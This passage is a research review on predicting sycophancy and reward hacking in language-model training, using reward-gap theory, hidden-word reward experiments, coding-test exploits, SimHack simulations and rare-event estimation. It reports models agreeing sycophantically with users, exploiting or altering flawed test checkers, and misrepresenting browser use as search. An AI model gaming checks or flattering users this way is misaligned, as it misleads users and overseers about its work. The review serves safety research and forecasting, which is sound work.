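Between the base model and the end of SFT, the rates changed by 8 to 35 percentage points. Preference training changed them by at most about 7 points and raised them in only four of the nine cases. The theorem's formula can't predict the largest changes in the table, because SFT doesn't reweight the model's own answers by a reward. A developer should therefore apply the formula to the model that comes out of SFT, not to the base model. Raters' preferences may still have contributed to the earlier changes, since other models that had been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data.

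### How biased labels produce a reward gap

Under the standard statistical model of preferences, if raters prefer one answer to another with probability P, the difference between the two rewards is log(P/(1 − P)). For example, if raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time, the agreeing answer's reward is 0.41 higher.

Shapira and colleagues measure label bias as the average of this logarithm over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer from the starting model. If the raters' choices fit the statistical model, a reward model with unlimited data learns a reward gap equal to the label bias. If the choices don't fit, the reward gap and the label bias can have opposite signs, but a large enough label bias towards agreement still guarantees that the reward gap also favours agreement.

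Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections even when the reward gap favours correction, so counting wins isn't enough. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. But their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the reward gap slightly favours correction.

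There is good evidence that raters favour answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset in terms of 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people had preferred. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

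The researchers also tested the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. These figures are closer to a worst case than to ordinary use, because the researchers picked each persuasive answer from 4,096 samples with the help of a similar preference model.

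Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They didn't test this, but it fits what happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it was sycophantic. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, OpenAI said the cause was overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users, who were rating replies to their own messages.

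### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took questions from public collections of trivia, common misconceptions and algebra problems, and added pressure from the user, either a wrong suggestion ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and scored them all with public reward models.

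The reward gap favoured agreement on 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher for objections than for suggestions. It was similar for reward models with 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so using a larger model within this range didn't solve the problem. Some of the gap may reflect style, because the instruction to agree may also have made answers more encouraging or confident, and the researchers didn't control for this.

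They then split the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-n sampling to a different model, an 8B Llama 3 that had been through SFT. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others, as predicted. If they had measured the gap on this model's own answers, the result would have been close to a mathematical necessity. They measured it on answers that other models were instructed to write, so the test shows that the gap can carry over from one model to another. However, they tested only the direction of the change, not the theorem's prediction of its size, and none of the models was a true base model.

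The evidence on RL is weaker. A publicly released version of the same Llama model, trained further with RL, was more sycophantic overall than the SFT version, even though the gap favoured correction on most prompts. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives more weight to prompts where the gap is large and the model is undecided. But the researchers didn't train the RL version on the reward models they had measured, so the comparison doesn't test the formula closely.

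Results from one starting model also don't always hold for another. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3, the model repeated users' mistakes less often. This form of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's own RL training, which used the same preference model. The two experiments differed in optimization method and prompts as well as starting model, so the cause is unclear. The theorem allows a single reward to have opposite effects on two models, since the covariance depends on which answers each model gives.

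### What has to exist before the calculation

The formula needs a finished reward model, so a developer who has only preference pairs can't use it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* shows that checking the preference labels for bias instead can miss a rise in sycophancy. In the preference data for OLMo 3 7B, 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with the user's stance. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false belief, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time. These figures gave no reason to expect more sycophancy, but DPO made the model drop correct answers under pressure 32% of the time, up from 12%.

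The increase seems to have come from the models that wrote the answers. For about half of the pairs, a 32B model wrote the preferred answers and a 0.6B model wrote the rejected ones, and the larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. After training on these pairs alone, the trained model's rate reached 35%, and with the labels reversed it fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models, the logarithm of the ratio between their rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

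This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which concerns the reward for agreeing on the prompts used to measure sycophancy. Only 11 examples in the dataset contained a factual correction from the user, so the labels contained almost no direct information about how a model should respond to an objection. DPO also has no separate reward model that a developer could have tested on such conversations beforehand.

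A developer who does have a reward model can use the same quantities to correct it. Shapira and colleagues prove that when log(m₁/m₀)/β is positive, subtracting it from the reward of agreeing answers keeps agreement at its starting rate and otherwise changes the result of training as little as possible. In the earlier example, the penalty at β = 1 would be 0.41, and the model would still agree 30% of the time. Shapira's team hasn't tried this in training. Doing so would require an automatic detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

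Both the prediction and the correction also require someone to name the behaviour in advance. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI asked its testers to focus on tone and style but gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but the company released it because users' ratings were good.

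## Predicting reward hacking from how often the model already does it

Shapira and colleagues' formula predicts how common a behaviour would be after ideal training, but not how many training steps that would take. The number of steps matters for reward hacking because a developer can stop a run before a hack becomes common. If the developer already knows of a hack and can detect it, the simplest forecast comes from sampling the starting model and counting how often it hacks.

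### A secret reward for one word

The experiments in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) used a hack that can be detected with certainty. Researchers at the AI company asked Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded every story that contained a chosen word, which no prompt mentioned. Each run used a different word and lasted 100 steps, with 128 stories per step. The researchers recorded when half of the stories contained the word.

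| Word | Starting frequency | Expected uses per step | Steps to 50% | Steps if growth were steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.6% | 107 | 0 | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.8% | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.6% | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 | 24 |
| copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 | 28 |

The last column assumes that the word's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), rise by the same amount c at every step. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive this rule for an idealised RL method that compares each attempt with the others in its group. Log-odds are zero at 50%, so

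steps to 50% = log((1 − p)/p) / c.

Halving a small starting frequency therefore adds (log 2)/c steps, no matter how small it already is. With c = 0.227, the rule fits both "forgotten" and "midnight", and each halving adds about three steps.

The rarer words took much longer than this because a step can reinforce a word only if at least one answer contains it. "Midnight" would appear about twice per step, but "Tuesday" would appear in only one step out of five or six. Heckel and colleagues also work out that if progress slows in proportion to how rare the rewarded answers are, halving a small starting frequency roughly doubles the wait. That is closer to the difference between "copper" and "Tuesday".

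Even "Tuesday" was in 47.7% of the stories by step 100, and its frequency was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that no frequency above zero is safe, and theory supports this in principle. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as a kind of natural selection, in which a behaviour that earns more than the average reward keeps becoming more common unless its starting probability is exactly zero.

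However, the theories disagree widely about the delay. If the starting frequency falls from 1% to 0.01%, the time to reach 50% doubles under steady growth, becomes ten times longer in Rad's model, and about a hundred times longer if rare answers limit progress. In practice, a run of fixed length does have a threshold. Each of these runs produced 12,800 answers, so a word that appears once in a billion answers would almost certainly never have come up.

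The figures for the rare words are rough. All the starting frequencies are multiples of 1/640, which suggests a sample of 640 stories with "Tuesday" in only one of them. The true frequency could then be between about 0.004% and 0.9%. The words also differ in how well they suit a forest story. Rewarding "copper" hardly affected the other tracked words, while rewarding "Tuesday" led the model to write a different kind of story, and the share containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points. Some of the delay may have come from this poor fit rather than low frequency.

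### Competition from the intended task

In a second set of experiments, the model also had a visible task, which was to write a short text that followed rules such as using no commas and having exactly five sentences. The reward was a weighted average of the score on these rules and a hidden reward for the word "silver". Prime Intellect changed how the rules counted towards the score:

| Visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half of answers contain "silver" |
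|---|---|---|
| Pass every rule at once | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hack appeared soonest when the model couldn't improve at the visible task, either because the task was too hard or because the score was already perfect. This happens because RL compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose the hidden word counts for 20% of the reward. If four answers all score zero on the visible task and one contains "silver", the word is the only thing training can reinforce. Now suppose the visible scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, and the last answer contains "silver". The total rewards are 0.72, 0.56, 0.40 and 0.60, which average 0.57. The answer with "silver" is only 0.03 above the average, while the best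 answer is 0.15 above it, so training mostly reinforces following the rules.

Two changes made the hack easier, though both might seem likely to block it. A rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, made a high visible score harder to reach, and the model then turned to the hidden reward. An instruction not to write about metals brought the hack forward from step 64 to step 41, and from step 66 to step 53 in a 3B model. The researchers suspect that mentioning metals made the model more likely to use the word "silver". If so, developers should measure the starting frequency with the exact prompts that training will use. However, Prime Intellect reports only one result for each setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

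Watching the hack rate during training gives little warning, because "silver" went from almost no answers to about half in roughly 20 steps. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) could forecast hacking while the visible rate was still low by questioning the model about its grader, but only after training had started.

### One trick for every problem

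The same thing can happen with a more realistic hack. In one coding setup, the post-trained model Qwen3-4B could earn the full reward either by solving a problem or by exploiting a flaw in how its tests ran. Before training in this setup, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. With 256 attempts per step, that is about one every four steps, much like "Tuesday". Hacking still rose sharply after 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models used the hack in about 79% of attempts at new problems.

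This is surprising, because the model initially solved about 20% of the training problems honestly, so correct solutions were some 200 times as common as hacks and earned the same reward. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours becomes dominant, but their analysis treats each prompt separately. The hack could probably overtake correct solutions because the same trick works on every coding problem, including those the model can hardly ever solve, whereas each problem needs its own correct solution.

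A hack also gains most on problems where no other attempt earns a reward. GRPO commonly divides each attempt's score by the spread of rewards in its group. In a group of 16 with one hack and 15 failures, the hack scores 3.9. If eight of the other attempts are correct, it scores 0.9. This fits the results in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), which used the same coding environment. Without monitoring, every run on a hard set of problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easy set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average.

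A hack that doesn't spread between problems may stay rare. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw. EleutherAI tried many versions of RL on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Hacking increased very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told the models to look for hacks.

SFT experiments suggest a reason. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B on examples of 13 kinds of hack and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for hacks, both models found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The two models were similarly able to find hacks, but only GPT-OSS had learned a general tendency to hack.

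Counting a model's existing hacks can also fail to separate models that will hack from models that won't. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models played the Countdown number game but could also pass by altering the problem or the program that checked their solutions. Only two of eight post-trained models learned to hack during RL. The researchers then gave the others SFT on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of them hacks. These models still hardly ever hacked when RL began, but several learned to within 100 steps. Two reached hacking rates of 80 to 90%, while Llama 3.1 8B never learned to hack.

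A rate of "nearly zero" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, so a more precise count might have separated some of these models. Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of hacks in the SFT examples while keeping the total at 2,000. All three small models started hacking later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. This is better evidence that the starting tendency matters than the comparison of different words, because the hack stayed the same.

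### Simulating a run before training

To account for these differences, a forecast has to include the prompts and training settings as well as the starting model. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, call this combination a recipe and try to predict when a recipe will lead to hacking. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts hack. If a run never reaches that level, they count its last step as the onset.

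They recorded 325 RL runs with post-trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, totalling more than 19 million attempts. In 305 of the runs, the model could interfere with the tests, as in the coding setup above. In the other 20, it could earn the full reward by handling only the examples shown in the prompt.

A higher starting rate did not always mean an earlier onset. In one comparison, the model that hacked more often before training took substantially longer to reach 50%. For the second loophole, simply counting the attempts that passed only the visible examples can be misleading. Among these attempts, ordinary wrong solutions were fairly common and answers that memorised the examples were much rarer, but the memorised answers took over during training.

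SimHack, the program that gives the paper its name, imitates a training run without using a language model. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack, or anything else. For the main loophole, Deng and colleagues estimate these by sampling the starting model 1,024 times on every prompt. Each simulated step then follows the course of a real one:

1. Take the prompts that the recipe schedules for this step.
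2. Draw the planned number of attempts at each prompt from its stored probabilities.
3. Score each attempt as GRPO would.
4. Use these scores to update the probabilities for every prompt, including prompts that weren't part of this step.

The update works on log-odds relative to "anything else". On each prompt, correct answers and hacks each have an offset, which starts at zero and is added to the starting log-odds. Leaving out a smoothing term, the rule is

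new offset = old offset + s × (A × old offset + b).

Here, s depends on the learning rate, A strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and b introduces new ones. SimHack computes A and b from the scores in the third step.

For example, suppose a prompt starts with 20% correct answers, 0.1% hacks and 79.9% other answers. If training adds 4 to the offset for hacks and 0.5 to the offset for correct answers, the hack rate rises to only 4.6%. Adding another 3 to the offset for hacks raises it to 49%. A tendency to hack can therefore build up for a long time before it is visible in the hack rate.

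SimHack also has to represent how a rewarded attempt at one problem affects all the others. With 992 prompts and two behaviours, a full table of these effects would have almost four million entries, far too many to learn from a few runs. SimHack instead gives each behaviour on each prompt two short lists of numbers, an outgoing list for how strongly it influences others and an incoming list for how strongly others influence it. Multiplying one behaviour's outgoing list by another's incoming list gives the effect of the first on the second.

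Deng and colleagues fit these numbers to real reference runs, choosing the values that make the recorded outcomes most likely. For a new recipe, they keep the same values, start from the new model's measured probabilities and simulate the run 100 times. This gives a range of possible onsets, which is more realistic than a single figure because real runs with the same recipe also differ.

### How accurate the forecasts were

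For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6B model with a single recipe, then used it to predict the onset in the 4B model for each of eight recipes. They compared these predictions with ten real runs of each recipe. As a baseline, they used five of the ten real runs to predict the median onset of the other five, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table gives the error in the predicted median onset.

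| Recipe for the 4B model | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 attempts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 attempts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
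| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The first row probably has zeros because hacking hardly ever reached 50% at the lower learning rate, so the last step counted as the onset in both real and simulated runs. Without this recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

A simulation can predict real runs better than other real runs do because onsets vary so much that the median of five runs is unreliable, while the median of 100 simulations depends much less on luck. The splits also put the baseline at a disadvantage, because when five of the ten runs are unusually early, the other five are unusually late. A prediction in the middle of all ten would have about half the baseline's error, which is roughly what SimHack achieved.

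SimHack also ranked the recipes by onset better than the five real runs did (rank correlation 0.85 versus 0.67), although eight recipes are too few to measure this precisely. All eight started from the same 4B model, so the model's overall hack rate before training could not have ranked them.

A developer who wants to stop a run in time needs to know about unusually early onsets more than typical ones. Deng and colleagues also predicted the step by which a fifth of the runs would have reached onset, and scored the predictions with a loss that penalises overestimates more heavily. SimHack had almost no advantage on this test. Its average loss was 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for predictions from the five real runs, and it did worse on three of the eight recipes.

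The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of the 4B model, and the simulations took almost no compute. But measuring the starting probabilities requires generating about a million answers, roughly as many as 20 full runs of the 4B model generate. A developer has to take these measurements only once for each starting model, so the method makes most sense for comparing many recipes.

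### Order, attempts and learning rate

The order of the prompts had a large effect on when hacking began. Putting easy problems first, as developers often do, led to an earlier onset than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems then come last, when correct answers are rare and compete little with hacks. This is consistent with the later onset that Wong and colleagues saw on easier problems, because their easy set replaced some of the hard problems, whereas putting easy problems first only postpones them.

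Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose a better order. They designed several orders by hand, simulated them, and trained real models with the four that looked most promising. On average, hacking began 96.6% later in these models than with four simpler orders (random, easiest first, most-hacked first and most-hacked last). The models also solved 4.7% more problems honestly before hacking began, measured as a relative increase. Across all eight orders, the simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

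The delay may be smaller than 96.6% when compared with a random order alone, because the simpler orders included easiest-first, which tends to speed up hacking. The researchers trained real models only with the hand-made orders that SimHack favoured, so some of the improvement may have come from how they designed those orders rather than from SimHack's selection.

The onset came earlier when the model made more attempts at each prompt. A larger group of attempts is more likely to contain a hack, just as it is more likely to contain a success. At a hack rate of 0.09%, the chance of at least one hack is 1.4% with 16 attempts and 5.6% with 64. However, the onset is measured in steps, and the model generates four times as many answers per step with 64 attempts per prompt as with 16, so it may not have needed fewer attempts to learn the hack.

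A lower learning rate makes every update smaller, so it should delay the intended learning as well as the hack. When comparing learning rates, a developer should look at how well the model solves problems honestly when hacking begins, not just at how many steps that takes.

### What a starting rate can compare

The two studies varied different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether the starting rate predicts hacking. In the forest stories, Prime Intellect changed only the hidden word and kept the model, task and settings the same, so starting frequency was one of the few differences between runs. SimHack's main test kept the same starting model and changed the recipe. A starting rate can help predict which of several hacks will appear first under one recipe, but not which of several recipes will delay a given hack longest. The experiments with "silver" support this,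 since the time to 50% ranged from 38 to 77 steps with the same word and model.

SimHack also relies on starting rates, but it uses a separate rate for each prompt and adds information from the reference runs about how hacking spreads. This makes it more accurate but narrower, because the influences it learns are specific to particular prompts, so a new recipe has to draw on the same collection of problems. Deng and colleagues tested it only with GRPO and two small models from one family, and nobody knows whether runs of a 0.6B model can predict the behaviour of a model hundreds of times larger.

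The reference runs also have to contain the hack the developer is worried about. If only the larger model can find it, the runs provide no information about how it spreads. The developer also needs to detect the hack reliably, which is harder for flattery or plausible false claims than for code that a program can test. An onset at 50% is a late warning for a serious hack, which may do harm when it appears in only 1% of answers.

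Finally, if a hack never appears in the samples for a prompt, its estimated starting probability is zero and its log-odds are undefined. SimHack then substitutes a small positive probability, and the predicted onset may depend on that arbitrary choice.

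## Estimating exploits too rare to sample

An RL run can find an exploit that is too rare to appear in any practical test of the starting model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. If the base model had used some exploit once in 100,000 answers, the run would have contained about 53 examples of it even without training making it more common. A test of 10,000 answers from the base model would have had a 90% chance of containing none.

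If a developer samples a model and finds no instances of an exploit, they learn only that it is rare, not how rare, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out. To estimate its rate, they have to sample from something that exploits more often and correct for the difference, or extrapolate from the prompts on which the model comes closest to exploiting.

### Beginning the model's reasoning for it

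EleutherAI tried the first approach on about 1,200 coding problems. Each problem has a deliberately flawed check and a sound one, and an exploit is any answer that passes the flawed check but fails the sound one. The prompts included hints about the flaw. The researchers used SFT to train GPT-OSS-20B, a post-trained reasoning model, on examples of 14 kinds of exploit. They saved checkpoints during training and measured how often this model, the subject model, used other kinds of exploit.

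A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it answers. The researchers assumed that a rare exploit would usually begin with thoughts about how to exploit the problem. Their method, reasoning interpolation, produces such thoughts in three steps:

1. Train another copy of GPT-OSS-20B, the donor, on problems followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between.
2. Let the donor reason and then answer. About 34% of its answers are exploits, and the reasoning generally shows the intention.
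3. Put the first few words of the donor's reasoning at the start of the subject model's reasoning, and let the subject model finish.

The donor's training examples contained no reasoning, so its reasoning should still resemble the subject model's. The researchers compared it with reasoning from a Qwen3 donor and reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request. The table shows how probable each kind of beginning was under the subject model at the first checkpoint, in nats, and how often the subject model went on to exploit.

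| Source of the beginning | Log-probability, 5 words | Exploits | Log-probability, 100 words | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor from the same model | −15.8 | 4.1% | −145.9 | 18.6% |
| Donor from another model family | −44.5 | 3.8% | −264.9 | 3.8% |
| Written by Claude | −28.8 | 0.5% | −327.9 | 0.9% |

With five words, the two donors led to exploits about equally often, but the subject model was typically about three trillion times more likely to write the first donor's words itself than the second's (a gap of 28.7 nats).

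A rate of 4.1% says little about how often the subject model exploits when nobody starts its reasoning. Importance sampling makes the correction:

estimated rate = average of [exploit × p(beginning) / q(beginning)]

Here "exploit" is 1 if the finished answer is an exploit and 0 if it isn't, p is the subject model's probability of writing that beginning, and q is the donor's. Suppose the donor writes a beginning once in 100 attempts and the subject model would write it once in a million. Each exploit that follows then counts as 1/10,000. If 4% of the answers are exploits and all the beginnings have this weight, the estimated rate is 4 in a million. A few hundred answers would be enough to estimate this rate, whereas direct sampling would need millions.

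### The wrong level

The researchers could test the estimates against direct counts because the subject model produced exploits often enough to count. At the early checkpoints, they used 64 answers to each problem.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | about 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 60 times too low |
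| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5 times too low |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 times too high |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.7 times too high |

The estimates became roughly right only when exploits were common enough to find without them. Two of the estimates are above 1, which is impossible for a rate but can happen when a few samples have very large weights. The first measured rate is rough because it comes from only two exploits in around 10,000 attempts, but even if the true rate were ten times lower, the estimate would still be about 10,000 times too low.

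In a run of 5.3 million answers, the estimated rate at the first checkpoint implies 0.016 exploits, while the measured rate implies about 1,500. Such an underestimate is dangerous because a developer relying on it would reasonably conclude that the run was safe.

The method failed because the donor's beginnings raised the subject of exploiting from the start, while most early exploits arose without the model mentioning it. Of the exploits that the subject model produced unaided at checkpoint 15, 62.5% contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" anywhere in the reasoning. The model had reasoned normally and happened to write code that passed the flawed check. By checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of exploits lacked such words, but in the rest, the first such word typically came 41% of the way through the reasoning.

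The formula is still unbiased in theory, because the donor can also write an ordinary beginning. But suppose only one donor sample in 100,000 begins in the way that leads to most real exploits. When that sample appears, its weight is large enough to make up for all the times it was missing. The researchers drew one to three answers for each combination of problem, checkpoint and length of beginning, so they would almost never see such a sample, and nearly every estimate would be too low.

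The method may work better for exploits that require deliberate planning. Four of the more complicated kinds first appeared in direct sampling at checkpoint 25, where their estimated rate was 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ and their measured rate was 9.9 × 10⁻⁴. But across the three earlier checkpoints, the estimate rose from 1.7 × 10⁻¹² to 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ and then fell to 9.0 × 10⁻⁸, with no measured rate for comparison.

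### A useful trend

Estimates that are inaccurate about an exploit's rate can still show whether that rate is rising. For each kind of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used the line's slope to predict whether the model would ever use that exploit in more than 10% of answers. The 16 cases were eight kinds of exploit in the subject model and the same eight in a control model trained on ordinary code and mathematics. The rate passed 10% in six cases, all in the subject model.

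| Basis for the prediction | AUROC, two checkpoints | AUROC, three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Donor from the same model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Donor from another model family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Beginnings written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of example exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The slope probably worked because it tracked deliberate exploiting, which was rare at first but accounted for most exploits later. The trend in the probability of example exploits (last row) predicted nothing, although computing that probability takes the least compute of any measurement a developer could make.

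However, the researchers point out that the test was easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from a model that had never trained on exploits. A predictor that could only tell the two models apart, and guessed at random within the subject model, would rank 54 of the 60 pairs of positive and negative cases correctly on average. That gives an AUROC of 0.90, the same as the score with two checkpoints. The perfect score with three checkpoints also required ranking the subject model's two negative cases below its six positive ones, which random guessing would do one time in 28.

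The researchers also used SFT where a real developer would use RL. EleutherAI had found it hard to produce reward hacking with RL on Qwen3 models, and its RL software didn't work reliably with GPT-OSS. SFT gives the model exploits to imitate, so their rate rises however rare they were at the start. But under RL the starting rate matters, and the method estimated that rate incorrectly.

The donor also has to learn from examples of the exploits, so the method can't detect an exploit that nobody has thought of. A trend requires at least two checkpoints. A developer could use the trend to stop a run early, but before training they can measure only the base model's level.

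### Better ways to sample

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) accurately estimated equally low rates in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, so rarity alone doesn't explain the failure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 1.6% of their 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 samples.

Instead of a donor, they used activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal states to make harmful answers more common. They kept the steered copy close to the original by either mixing the two models' next-token probabilities or switching back to the original after the first tokens. They used a tenth of the requests to search for the settings that should give the least noisy estimates. For most requests, the estimates agreed with those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times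 fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about one in 10,000.

That is close to the exploit rate at EleutherAI's first checkpoint. The result was probably better because harmful answers to these requests mostly share one feature, the lack of a refusal, and steering acts directly on refusal. Accidental exploits have no such common feature. Neither group could check an estimate of one in a billion, because that would require billions of direct samples.

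*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second model. It draws every token from the original model but pauses at intervals to decide which partial answers to continue. Suppose 1,000 partial answers each have a weight of 1/1,000, and 10 of them look promising. The method continues 500 copies of the promising ones and 500 of the rest. The promising group's total weight stays at 0.01, so each of its copies has a weight of 0.00002. If five of those copies end in the rare behaviour and none of the other answers do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000.

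The model's internal states show which partial answers look promising. Choosing poorly among them makes the estimate noisier but not biased, and a share of the samples always goes to ordinary reasoning. This method might have caught more of the accidental exploits. But EleutherAI's estimator was also unbiased, and that doesn't guarantee that a sample of practical size will give an accurate estimate.

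### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how a model will behave on far more queries than anyone has tested. They first measure each test query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. Most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries where p is highest, so they look at how the highest values grow with the number of queries. They give each query a score of −log(−log p), which rises with p, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

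log(share of queries above the score) ≈ a × score + b.

Extending the line gives the score that one query in 10,000 or one in 100,000 should exceed. Suppose one test query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the line is straight, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. One query in 10,000 should then reach 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should reach 1.7%. So even if all 1,000 test queries look safe, the forecast can show a noticeable risk among 100,000.

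In the main test, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous information to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models and, unusually, the base models behind them. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast the highest p among 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off.

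The line can't account for a kind of query that the test set lacks. If one query in 10,000 is especially risky, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic, with p as the chance that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest p was too low for all eleven models they tried. They prove that a missing kind of query lowers the forecast, and so does a tail of scores that bends upwards from the line, while random noise usually raises it. Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast fits, which doesn't help a developer who wants to measure a starting model as it is.

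### What a forecast for training would need

Training is easier to forecast than deployment in one respect, because the developer already has the prompts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run went through its questions 1.6 times, which works out to about 208,000 distinct questions. A developer could test a random 1,000 of them and extrapolate about 200-fold, which is within the range Jones and colleagues tested.

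The developer can also sample in the actual training environment, which can greatly affect the estimate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations with an unreleased OpenAI model to predict how often it would misbehave. Their largest error was for cases where the model used the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, mostly because the replay didn't reproduce the live system closely enough.

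Measuring p is harder for exploits. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed answer, which a developer can compute exactly from the model's output probabilities, however small it is. An exploit can take countless forms, so the developer would have to estimate p by sampling. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query, too few to score any query with a p of one in a million. They suggest importance sampling for such cases, but a sampler that overlooks accidental exploits would distort the scores and the line fitted to them.

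The developer would also need the chance that an exploit appears anywhere in the run, not just the highest p. If each prompt gets 16 attempts and the model doesn't change, this is

1 − product over prompts of (1 − p)^16.

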